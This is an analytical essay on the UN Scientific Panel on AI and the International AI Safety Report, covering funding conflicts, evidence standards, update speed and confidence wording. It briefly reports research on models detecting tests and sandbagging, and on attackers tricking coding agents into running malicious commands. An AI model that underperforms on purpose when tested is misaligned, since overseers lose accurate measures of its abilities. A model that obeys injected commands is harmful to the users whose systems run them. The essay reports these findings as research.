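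Barral's remarks in New York on the day of the brief raise the same problem. When AFP asked about recent warnings of catastrophe, particularly one from a former Anthropic employee, Barral answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). The two co-chairs, neither of whom works for a company that builds leading models, also called for a calmer debate at the same event. Barral may simply have been giving a scientist's opinion, but the audience will find it harder to take it that way from a Google executive, who could be playing down the dangers of Google's own technology.

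### The July critique

A week after the Panel published its preliminary report, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the Panel was asking the public to trust its members because they were scientists. The five researchers, from Umeå University in Sweden, pointed out that the Panel had named its donors but had not published the amounts or conditions of their donations, or any member's declaration of interests. They added that these omissions are not evidence of capture.

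Tucker and colleagues also object to the content. The Panel warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and firms, but three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth pay for its work. It also gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel does not explain how it chose its topics, so readers cannot tell whether it weighed their importance or the emphasis simply reflects who its members are. They do not doubt the integrity of the members whose interests match the emphasis.

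They go too far when they say that neither the report nor the Panel's other documents address independence from states. The report contains a statement that the Panel had full discretion over its content, and the UN says it does not review or approve the findings. On money and personal interests, however, the criticism holds. They make five recommendations:

1. Publish the method by which the Panel weighs evidence, chooses priorities and settles disagreements, including what counts as consensus.
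2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, submitted evidence and replies to outside experts.
3. Present competing scientific views where members disagree, with calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is.
4. Publish all members' interests and all donors' amounts and conditions, and create a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal and attention to balance in author teams.
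5. Pay for the Panel from pooled or ring-fenced contributions, and put a firewall between its scientific work and its secretariat.

Tucker and colleagues assign the changes on interests, funding and the secretariat to governments and the UN Secretariat, and the rest to the Panel. This gives the Panel too little responsibility. Its co-chairs and vice-chairs already have to write its rules of procedure, so they could set up a conflict-of-interest committee themselves. Members could also publish their own declarations without waiting. Pooling the money, however, requires the donors' agreement, and the Panel has little bargaining power because it has just struggled to find four donors.

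Publishing records of deliberation would also have drawbacks. Members might speak less freely, particularly if they worried about how their employers or governments would react, and someone would have to write up dozens of meetings. Publishing declarations of interest and donor amounts would have much smaller drawbacks.

The critics disclose ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network, which is awkward for an article that criticises a panel with Omidyar funding, though the criticism hardly reads as a favour to the donor. Readers can judge that for themselves because the information is on the page. (It doesn't include amounts either.)

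### The Byline Times investigation

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported on 25 September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The headline is Byline Times's description of the UN's response. "Conflicts" could refer to interests that members had declared and the UN considered manageable, or to ones they should have declared but did not. The headline alone does not establish that any donor influenced a finding.

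Indirect financial ties to AI companies would be easy to miss on an ordinary disclosure form. A researcher could honestly list a charitable grant, but readers would also need to know whether the person behind the charity owns part of an AI company. A good form would include a question about such ownership, limited to what the researcher could reasonably be expected to know.

### How other bodies handle conflicts

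Older bodies differ mainly in who can see members' declarations of interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU market, has a searchable public database of individual members' forms. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

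People may answer more fully if their forms are confidential, since they can mention a spouse's job or a shareholding without making it public. But everyone else then has to trust the committee. Public forms let journalists and rival scientists spot conflicts the committee missed, though they reduce members' privacy.

Tucker and colleagues favour publishing each member's interests because a few companies hold so much of the power over AI. Another reason is that the Panel now writes about incidents at named companies, which has made its position more like the medicines agency's. The agency judges products on which particular companies stand to make or lose a lot of money, whereas the IPCC mostly assesses the climate. The Panel still needs something like the IPCC's committee, because someone must decide what to do about a conflict once it is published.

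The EU has stricter rules for the scientific panel that helps it enforce its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel's experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and they must make their declarations of interest public. The chair and secretariat consider possible conflicts when they choose someone to lead a task. The Commission also pays experts for tasks its AI Office requests, so they depend a little less on an employer's support than the IPCC's unpaid authors do.

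The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The AI Office has a legal duty to manage and prevent conflicts of interest among them. The strictness makes sense because a simple majority of these experts can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission may then investigate the company that makes it. The UN Panel has less need for a complete ban because it can embarrass a company but has no power over it.

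### Would a ban remove the people who know most?

Companies build the leading AI models, so their employees know things about the models that outsiders do not. A panel that excluded everyone with industry ties could be independent but poorly informed. The International Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument when it asked that company scientists be eligible for the UN body.

The Panel's membership only modestly supports this argument. None of the four members at large US firms works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Tadesse and Barral work largely on applications such as health and development, and only Nickel's official biography mentions frontier AI. The Panel would lose expertise without these four members, but even with them it has little insight into the most advanced laboratories.

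The September brief also shows that a panel can get information from companies without having their employees as authors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an independent investigation by METR. This worked because both companies had chosen to disclose what had happened, which the Panel could not have forced them to do.

The EU's experts can ask the Commission to demand information from a model provider if a third of them support the request, although the AI Office may refuse. They can therefore do without company insiders more easily than the UN Panel can, and it would be a mistake to copy the EU's ban on company ties without also copying its power to get information.

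A ban would also exclude members whom the UN Panel needs for other reasons. Among its eight members from African countries, Tadesse works for Microsoft, Awa Bousso Dramé runs the company CoastGIS, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, which develops language technology for Africa. A rule aimed at Silicon Valley companies could easily exclude some of the people best able to assess how well AI works in African languages. A rule based on the size of a member's tie to a company, or on whether the company develops frontier models, would exclude fewer of them.

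The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise during the negotiations. The core committee would have no members with direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. An industry council would advise the committee on new risks and trends. The Initiative wanted this council to include smaller firms and businesses that use AI, as well as the large developers. A separate council would represent civil society.

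This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of including industry experts, because they can explain how a model works without voting on how dangerous it is. They can still leave out facts, and three well-informed specialists could dominate a small working group, but the independent members would at least have the final say over the text.

The Panel could adopt much of this under its present rules, which allow it to form working groups and consult outside experts. The four members from large US firms can keep their seats, which run until February 2029. When a brief concerns their employer or a direct competitor, they could answer their colleagues' technical questions and leave the drafting and approval to others.

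## Which evidence is admitted and how fast it is published

Even a panel with no ties to industry has to work with whatever research exists. Much of the research on advanced AI comes from the companies that build it, and much of the rest has not yet been published in a journal. Assessors can wait for better evidence, but by the time it is available, the systems they are writing about may be out of date.

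### How a source gets into an assessment

Authors start by searching for evidence. A team that wants to know whether AI agents can break into a company's network unaided might search research databases, follow up the references in good papers and ask colleagues what they have missed. Inclusion rules determine which kinds of document count, including whether the team accepts company blog posts or preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal to review them. The search ends at a cut-off date, so that the authors can stop reading and reviewers can check a fixed set of sources. The authors then weigh the evidence. If two studies disagree, the authors need to ask how many systems each one tested, how closely the test resembled a real network, and who paid for it.

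Journals have already reviewed most of the literature that the IPCC uses, according to *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter in a book on the organisation. The chapter describes peer review as uneven in quality and without universal standards, so a journal's approval is a useful filter but does not guarantee that a paper is sound.

The IPCC also admits evidence from outside journals, including conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry and research institutions. According to its fact sheet on literature (IPCC, 2024), this is partly because practical experience of cutting emissions or adapting to climate change is often not published in journals. Authors who use such material have "a special responsibility" to check its quality, and reviewers can ask for copies of anything that is hard to find. The last full assessment cited more than 66,000 sources.

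For that IPCC assessment, journals had to accept a paper roughly one to three months before the authors finished their final draft. This gap is shorter than the IPCC's reputation for slowness suggests. Much of the delay comes earlier, while journals review the papers, or later, while governments go through the summary.

After almost four decades, the IPCC is still working out what evidence it can admit. Its *Background material* (2026) for two workshops raises the questions of how to engage with Indigenous knowledge and whether the IPCC or the holders of that knowledge should synthesize it.

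The UN Panel's account of how it produced its preliminary report covers its meetings and legal status but gives no search method, inclusion rules or cut-off date. The members evidently kept adding sources until at least a month before publication, since they cite an Associated Press story from 1 June 2026.

### Nineteen references

The table sorts 19 sources by the form in which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites them, as one way to see what evidence the Panel admits. These are references 19 to 37, cited in the opening of the main evidence chapter and in the next section, on how AI capabilities are outrunning attempts to measure them. Each source counts once, and a paper counts as peer-reviewed only if its entry names a journal or conference proceedings.

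| Type of source | Number | Entries in the Panel's list |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 9 | 22, 23, 25, 28–32, 34 |
| Peer-reviewed journal or conference paper | 4 | 24, 26, 27, 33 |
| Table of benchmark scores | 2 | 19, 20 |
| Database of AI incidents or risks | 2 | 36, 37 |
| Another assessment (the AI Safety Report) | 1 | 21 |
| Government document | 1 | 35 |

Only about a fifth of the sources are peer-reviewed in this sense. The count slightly understates peer review, because researchers often cite the preprint of a paper that a conference has since accepted. This is true of at least one of the nine, a 2023 paper on detecting lies from a language model's internal activity. The sample is also small and comes from the fastest-moving part of the subject. In its sections on health and education, the Panel relies much more on journal articles, including a Lancet paper on breast-cancer screening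 and a randomised trial of AI tutoring in Turkish schools.

If the Panel had kept only the four peer-reviewed papers, its newest source would have dated from May 2025, more than a year before the report. It would have lost all its benchmark scores, its evidence that standard tests have become too easy, and the paper showing that models can often detect when they are being tested. Under the IPCC's rules it could have kept all 19 sources, because those rules allow unreviewed material if the authors check it. But the Panel's members would have had to check most of the sources in this section in about three months, whereas IPCC authors do this for only a minority of theirs.

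Peer review can also come too late to help much. On 19 March 2025, METR published its study of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. The Panel cites both that version and the one in conference proceedings, which its reference list dates to 2026. An assessor who waited for the conference version would have missed months in which governments were already discussing the result.

Benchmark scores need as much weighing as the other evidence in the sample, even though they look the most solid. The Panel gives 19% as the best score in January 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives about 10% for the beginning of that year. The figures differ by almost a factor of two, although Bengio was involved in both accounts. The two accounts may have used different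 versions of the test or counted different models. Scores can also depend on who ran the test and how much computing power the model had. Combining the lower starting figure with the Panel's 88% for 2026 would give a larger rise than either source supports.

### What developers choose to share

At least two of the nine preprints, OpenAI's GDPval and Anthropic's Clio, come from AI developers. GDPval is a test based on real work tasks, and Clio is a method for studying how people use Anthropic's models. The Panel relies more heavily on companies in its discussion of how developers restrict their riskiest models, where all six references are documents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

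Relying on a company's own account is reasonable for establishing what it has promised to do, since nobody else can supply the text of its policy. An admission of failure is also fairly credible, because the company had a reason to keep quiet. Assessors should be much more careful with claims that flatter the company. For example, the Panel writes that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but its only reference is a blog post by the chief executive of one developer, Google. The Panel also describes a health assistant that was 93% accurate in the first sorting of patients, compared with 85% for a foreign rival. It cites a trade magazine article about a product from Sber, a Russian bank and technology company, but doesn't name the product or the company in its text.

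The Panel acknowledges that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The Panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders test independently.

Selective sharing can mislead people even if every published number is correct. If a company runs 12 tests for dangerous abilities and publishes only the nine with reassuring results, an assessor who reads all nine carefully will still reach the wrong conclusion, and a journal reviewer would probably do no better. Only someone with a list of all the tests the company ran could tell that three results were missing.

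Even basic figures on AI use depend on what companies decide to count. The Panel says more than a billion people use conversational AI each week, but notes in a footnote that each provider reports its own users and none publishes a comparable total across platforms. Adding the companies' figures would double-count anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Even with full disclosure, the tests themselves have weaknesses. The answers may have been in a model's training data. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Examining a model's internals for signs of dishonesty could help, but for closed models this requires deeper access than companies usually give outsiders.

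### The evidence dilemma

Both AI bodies say their work helps with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The UN Panel stresses the danger of waiting, while Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early.

The idea is sound, but it overstates how inevitable the delay is. Some evidence takes time to gather. Nobody can observe in 2026 what growing up with chatbots does to a person by the age of 30, and the effects of AI on a country's productivity may take years to appear. Other evidence already exists inside companies, which could publish it now. Some is missing for lack of funding. The Panel notes, for instance, that few organisations have invested enough in realistic tests of AI agents, which cost more to build than knowledge quizzes.

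Governments can often get evidence sooner without first deciding how strictly to regulate AI. They can pay for tests, give their statistical offices access to data on AI use, or require companies to report accidents. The EU, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. This is an early intervention that also produces evidence, and if it turns out to be a mistake, it is easier to undo than, for example, a ban on a whole class of model.

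The Panel points out that most studies of AI's effects come from rich countries and English-language settings. Economists have also concentrated on large firms and formal jobs. More evidence from the same places would not fill these gaps, so a minister in a country where most people work informally could wait several years for conclusive data that doesn't apply to their country.

### Annual reports, Key Updates and briefs

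The AI Safety Report began as an annual publication, but its writers soon found that too slow. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl issued the first Key Update, a shorter report between full editions, and explained that it was needed because of how much had changed that year. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. In January, leading systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. By August, they had the same success rate on tasks that take over two hours. Models trained to reason step by step were new when the January report came out, and by October millions of people were using them every day.

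The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) came out on 15 October and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second key update* (2025) followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. Splitting the subject let the writers publish each part when it was ready. The Expert Advisory Panel still gave outside technical feedback, as it does on full editions (Bengio, 2025, *Second Key Update*).

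The timing was uneven, however. The first update came almost nine months after the first full report of January 2025, so a policymaker who needed help in August had only the January edition. The second update and the second full report then followed within about four months of the first update.

The UN Panel had to produce its preliminary report much faster, in about three months, and its members met online about four times a week. The report covers seven fields, from agriculture to cybersecurity, and has 386 numbered references. To reach agreement in that time, the Panel aimed for broad consensus and did not expect each member to endorse every point.

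The text shows signs of the rush. In the executive summary, the Panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics section, it writes that roughly 60% of employment in the United States is in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The second version matches the dates in the title of the study the Panel cites, so the summary, the part most officials will read, has the wrong year and omits the country. The reference list includes the AI Safety Report twice and repeats a study of flattering chatbots in consecutive entries. The disclaimer describes members' agreement as broad but not "unilateral", where the Panel presumably meant "unanimous".

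None of these errors affects a main conclusion, and a report in July was probably more useful to the governments meeting in Geneva that month than one with fewer errors in October would have been. But the jobs figure is the kind of mistake an outside economist would have caught quickly, and the Panel left its wider consultation with outside experts until after publication.

Thematic briefs let the Panel respond even faster. The preliminary report listed possible topics, including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but the first brief instead covered the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The incident took place between May and July, and the Panel published the brief on 21 September, less than three months after it ended.

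The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI saved time by publishing its brief as an "advance unedited version". On the brief's web page, the Panel promises to post updates at the same link and list earlier versions below, so readers can see what has changed. The Panel could also move quickly because the two companies and METR had already done the investigation.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), links the brief's release to the week when world leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly. The timing probably helped the brief reach readers, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the Panel published then because the work was ready or because the leaders were there.

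### How quickly a finding ages

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out for itself how an unfamiliar environment behaves. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

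An assessor who wrote in the spring that AI could barely attempt such problems would have been right. If an annual report had published that claim in July, it would have been badly out of date by November, about six months before the next edition. In an assessment on the IPCC's timetable, the claim might have been wrong before the authors finished their first draft.

Replacing "under 1%" with "100%" would not have been enough, because someone would still have to explain which figure answers the policymaker's question. Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra's 100% is more relevant to a government worried about what a determined company could build, while the standard set-up is fairer for comparing models.

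The UN Panel describes two tests of AI agents on research and engineering tasks, then warns that the scores are a "floor, not a ceiling" because models have improved since the tests. This reasoning works for capabilities, which rarely decline, but not for every result in the report. The Panel also cites a 2025 study in which attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The current rate could be higher or lower, since developers may have fixed the weaknesses or attackers may have found better tricks.

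Other findings go out of date slowly. A few companies in two countries built most of the leading models in 2025 and still do, and governments will depend on those companies for test data until the rules change. A report could still be quite a good guide to who controls AI after it has become useless as a guide to what AI can do.

### AI tools for reading the literature

AI is an obvious thing to try when there is too much research to assess in the time available. The last IPCC assessment had more than 700 authors and ran to about 8,000 pages. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) considers using AI to find relevant papers, draft a synthesis of them, and answer readers' questions about the finished report. It cites work suggesting that AI agents can carry out a systematic review in hours, while people need months.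 It also cites a warning that this could flood the literature with poor reviews.

The UN Panel reports that AI has cut the work of screening papers by roughly 60% in some settings. Its source is a single article in the *Journal of Dentistry*. The reduction in workload is also easier to establish than the number of relevant papers the tool discarded, which is what an assessor most needs to know.

A made-up example shows why that is hard to check. Suppose a search finds 10,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant, and a tool discards 6,000 of them, including ten of the relevant ones. The tool has cut the reading by 60% but lost 5% of the relevant papers. A check of 300 discarded papers, chosen at random, has about a 60% chance of finding none of the ten. If the ten have something in common, such as coming from one region or using unusual terms, losing them could change a conclusion.

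Errors in summaries are easier to find, provided someone checks for them. A language model learns to produce text that reads well, but a false sentence can read as well as a true one. The Panel gives the example that swapping one person's name for another's leaves a sentence fluent but may make it false. Buck and colleagues add that models can invent plausible information, give different answers to the same question and lose the fine distinctions in scientific writing. Linking each answer to a passage in a source reduces the risk of invention, but the model can still misread the passage.

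Buck and colleagues think searching across languages could bring in research that English-speaking authors overlook. The Panel's own evidence suggests caution about using machine translation for the languages that would benefit most. In the study of Tigrinya that supplied the Panel's example about antibiotics, machine translation also turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes, errors that an author who could not read Tigrinya would have no way of noticing.

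These tools move the work from reading to checking, and Buck and colleagues expect that heavy use of AI agents would turn IPCC authors into expert verifiers. They also worry that a faster process could not replace the shared understanding that hundreds of researchers reach by arguing over the evidence. Governments accept the result partly because of how the researchers reached it. All member governments would have to agree to any IPCC policy on AI. Critics could also use the same tools to produce rival versions of a report from the same literature.

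In assessments of AI, some of the companies being assessed also make the best tools for screening papers, so a panel could end up using OpenAI's model to decide which papers about OpenAI to read. Screening with models from two companies and comparing which papers each one discards would reduce this problem a little.

### Should reports update continuously?

A report would not become badly out of date if its authors revised it whenever the evidence changed. Buck and colleagues note that people frequently ask the IPCC for shorter, more up-to-date reports. They expect people used to instant answers from AI to find a cycle of five to seven years even harder to accept. The UN Panel's September brief already has the right format for continual revision, with dated versions available at a single link.

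The IPCC, by contrast, allows short Technical Papers between assessments but requires authors to base them on material already in its reports (IPCC 2018). Its process for correcting errors covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. The "under 1%" figure would therefore not count as an error and would stand until the next assessment.

That is too rigid for AI, but there are good reasons for it. Governments negotiating over a text need to know that they have all read the same version and that it went through the full process. Frequent revision would also take up a lot of the experts' time, and the UN Panel's members have other jobs.

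A bigger objection is that the newest evidence is usually the least checked. On the day a company releases a model, most available scores come from the company itself. Independent tests follow over the next weeks or months, and evidence of harm can take longer. A panel that updated its findings with every release would therefore base each update mostly on the developer's own scores, and might spend much of its time correcting what it had written a month earlier.

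It makes more sense to update different parts of the assessment at different speeds. Benchmark scores could go in a public table, updated weekly, that shows each test's date, its set-up and who ran it. Judgements about what the scores mean could wait for the annual report, but the Panel could issue a brief if a result contradicts the last one. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose data the Panel used for its benchmark chart, already keeps a database of scores, so the Panel would mainly have to choose which scores matter and tell governments when a new result overturns something it has written.

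## How reports state confidence and disagreement

Even up-to-date test scores do not show a minister how confident the experts are in their interpretation of them. Ordinary words convey that confidence poorly. When a panel writes that AI "may" cause a disaster, one member might have a 1% chance in mind and another 40%, and both can agree to the sentence.

### The IPCC's two scales

Since its 2001 assessment, the IPCC has given its authors guidance on how to state confidence in their findings. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for confidence and another for likelihood.

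Confidence is how much the authors trust a finding. They first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they grade the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both grades to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is highest when several independent lines of good evidence give the same result. There is no formula, so two teams could grade the evidence identically and still choose different levels. A confidence level is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean that a finding is 80% likely to be true.

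Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a fixed band:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so "likely" can include a probability of 99%. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea. They should state the likelihood of an event only if they have high or very high confidence in the estimate. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95%, to the words when authors know enough to give one.

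The IPCC has found it hard to apply the scales consistently. Its three working groups used different ones in 2007. The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and made six recommendations on evidence and uncertainty. One of them, reproduced in the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), was that every working group should use a qualitative scale in its Summary for Policymakers. In the next assessment, author teams still combined confidence and likelihood in different ways, often without explaining how.

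### One AI claim on both scales

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. It gives no level of confidence for this finding, but a reader can try to estimate one.

METR measured the trend directly, which strengthens the evidence, but the Panel attributes the figure to a single study. Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, provides some support because it has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. However, both measures rely on test tasks, so they could share a weakness if tests overstate what AI can do in a real office. "Medium evidence, high agreement" seems fair, and the IPCC could rate that as medium or high confidence.

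Likelihood matters when a government asks about the future. Suppose agents can manage eight-hour tasks at the start of a year, and the government asks whether they will manage 40-hour tasks by the end. At the fast end of the Panel's range of doubling times, they would reach 64 hours, and at the slow end only about 26. Reaching 40 hours requires a doubling time of at most about 5.2 months, a threshold that falls within the measured range.

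Suppose the authors think the trend has an 80% chance of continuing and, if it does, a 75% chance of being fast enough. If they also think the agents will almost certainly fall short if the trend doesn't continue, the overall probability of success is about 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. On the IPCC's scale, success is "likely" if the trend continues but only "about as likely as not" overall. Both statements are correct, but they could lead to opposite newspaper headlines. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to judge a condition and its consequence separately, which would at least show readers the difference.

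Authors with only medium confidence in their estimate are not supposed to state a likelihood for the event. This rule keeps weak guesses from looking precise, but in AI it would remove many of the numbers that governments most want. An AI panel could reasonably relax the rule and print both the likelihood and the confidence level, as in "about 60%, medium confidence".

### How readers interpret the words

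Readers can misunderstand "very likely" even when a report defines it. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed IPCC sentences to more than 10,000 people, in 25 samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages, and asked what probability the authors had meant. One sentence described more frequent heatwaves and heavy rain as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 90%. Most people gave answers closer to 70%. In general, readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities nearer 50% than the authors had intended.

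Some participants saw the same sentences with the numerical range printed beside the words. Their answers were closer to the IPCC's definitions, and they distinguished more clearly between the terms. The pattern was similar across countries and languages. However, many participants still gave numbers outside the range they were shown.

These were members of the public, and officials who read such reports for a living may do better. But the audience also includes ministers, journalists and voters, few of whom will look up a definition on another page. Printing the range adds only a few characters per sentence, so it is about the easiest reform either AI body could make.

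Numbers would also help because readers may interpret a probability word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, as Mastrandrea and colleagues mention in passing. The same person could then assign different probabilities to an "unlikely" product delay and an "unlikely" loss of control over AI, even if the authors meant 10% both times.

### The wording of the AI reports

The UN Panel's preliminary report has no fixed scale for confidence or likelihood. The Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on productivity, jobs and the environment. This list is useful, but it only identifies whole subjects that lack confident conclusions, and a minister usually needs to know how confident the Panel is in a particular claim.

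The Panel's report and its co-chair describe the pace of AI progress in four different ways. The executive summary says progress is rapid and "in some areas accelerating". A few pages later, the report says measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities", without limiting this to some areas. The chapter on AI science calls improvement only "potentially accelerating". At the launch, according to the United Nations transcript, co-chair Maria Ressa said of the pace, "It is accelerating." A careful reader could take any of these as the Panel's view, and a requirement to attach a level of confidence to the finding would have made the members choose one.

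Bengio and colleagues are more careful about the kinds of evidence behind the AI Safety Report. In the 2026 introduction they explain that some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical evidence, while the case for others rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This is roughly the evidence half of the IPCC's confidence scale. But they leave "likely" and "plausible" undefined in the summary and introduction. They use "likely" both for an estimate that a good survey could settle, that AI adoption remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and for an undated forecast that AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks.

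### Who has to agree

Calibrated words can show that a group is unsure, but not whether all its members are equally unsure or half are certain and the other half think them wrong. Whether readers can tell the difference depends on the report's rules for dissent.

The UK government's 2024 procedures for the AI Safety Report say that the authors should state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The chair has the final say but first tries to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. These procedures covered the two versions of the first report, but the UK government was still describing the right to note dissent in July 2025, during work on the second report.

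One advantage of giving the chair the last word is that the text need not be limited to what the most reluctant person will accept. Oddly, though, only the nominees of governments and international organisations have the right to dissent. Under the rules, the writers and senior advisers had no similar right. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that it is a "normal technology". Readers would learn a lot from knowing which sentences each of them would have changed.

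The contributors admit in general terms that they disagree. In the first full edition, they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" (quoted in Knott's seminar slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*). In 2026 they wrote that they "differ on some points".

The UN Panel has published even less. It says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, but its FAQ contains no rule for reaching agreement or recording dissent. The "broad consensus" it claims for the preliminary report could mean that one of the 40 members objected to a finding or that 15 did. At the launch, Ressa went further and called the contents "the minimum we all agree on", which cannot be true of all of them, since the Panel does not expect its members to endorse every point. Tucker and Dignum's demand that the Panel make its disagreements visible looks reasonable on this evidence alone.

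### Do consensus bodies play things down?

Ressa also told reporters that they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said the group works towards a middle position because its 40 scientists come from different backgrounds and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

Climate researchers have made a similar argument about the IPCC. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), reviewed comparisons of past projections with what happened and concluded that scientists had more often underestimated climate change than exaggerated it. They attributed this largely to professional norms, because scientists value restraint and scepticism, and a dramatic claim that turns out wrong damages a reputation more than a dull one. In their 2007 sea-level projections, for example, IPCC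 authors left out a possible acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because they did not think the research could support a number. The omission was defensible, but many readers took the resulting upper figure for a worst case.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) likewise describes how groups may leave out or play down extreme outcomes because they agree most easily on expected outcomes backed by numerical estimates. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks.

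There is also evidence against "least drama". In the same 2007 assessment, IPCC authors wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, a badly sourced claim that the IPCC withdrew in 2010. That year, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency reviewed the regional chapters and found that the authors had tended to pick out the most serious negative effects for their summaries. They had a reason to do so, since governments want to hear about dangers. Brysse and colleagues also worked from particular cases, which cannot establish how often a whole assessment errs in each direction.

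Underestimates of AI progress are even harder to blame on the consensus procedure. The UN Panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted, and those experts had not negotiated a text with anyone. If individual researchers underestimate AI, a consensus body will repeat their mistake, and dropping the consensus requirement would not correct it.

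Ressa's "floor" also depends on negotiation removing only alarming claims, but a member who doubts that AI will transform medicine can hold out against an optimistic sentence too. The Panel called the potential benefits "enormous" and warned that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Neither statement is timid. The Panel probably gave up precision to get agreement, because nearly everyone can accept "may".

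Mastrandrea and colleagues instead warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, which makes their ranges too narrow. This can happen whether the group's central estimate is too low or too high, and either way, readers learn too little about the extremes.

### Ways to show disagreement

Recording minority views lets a policymaker see what the objection is and, if the dissenters write well, why they hold it. But a footnote can make one person's objection look widely shared. It also gives any government that dislikes a finding something to quote, which is a real danger when many of the people entitled to a footnote work for governments. Giving the number of dissenters and their reasons would reduce the first problem, but not the second.

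A range of expert estimates takes up less space but can leave a minister with almost nothing to act on. The economic forecasts in the UN Panel's survey range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. Without knowing roughly how many economists hold each view, officials can pick the forecast that suits their budget.

The Panel sets the estimate of under 1%, which is a total over ten years, beside a survey median of about 1.2%, which is an annual rate and would add up to about 6% in five years. Because the two numbers look close, a policymaker could easily think the estimates agree. The Panel also describes the 1.2% in its main text as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in a footnote simply as productivity growth, some of which would presumably happen without AI.

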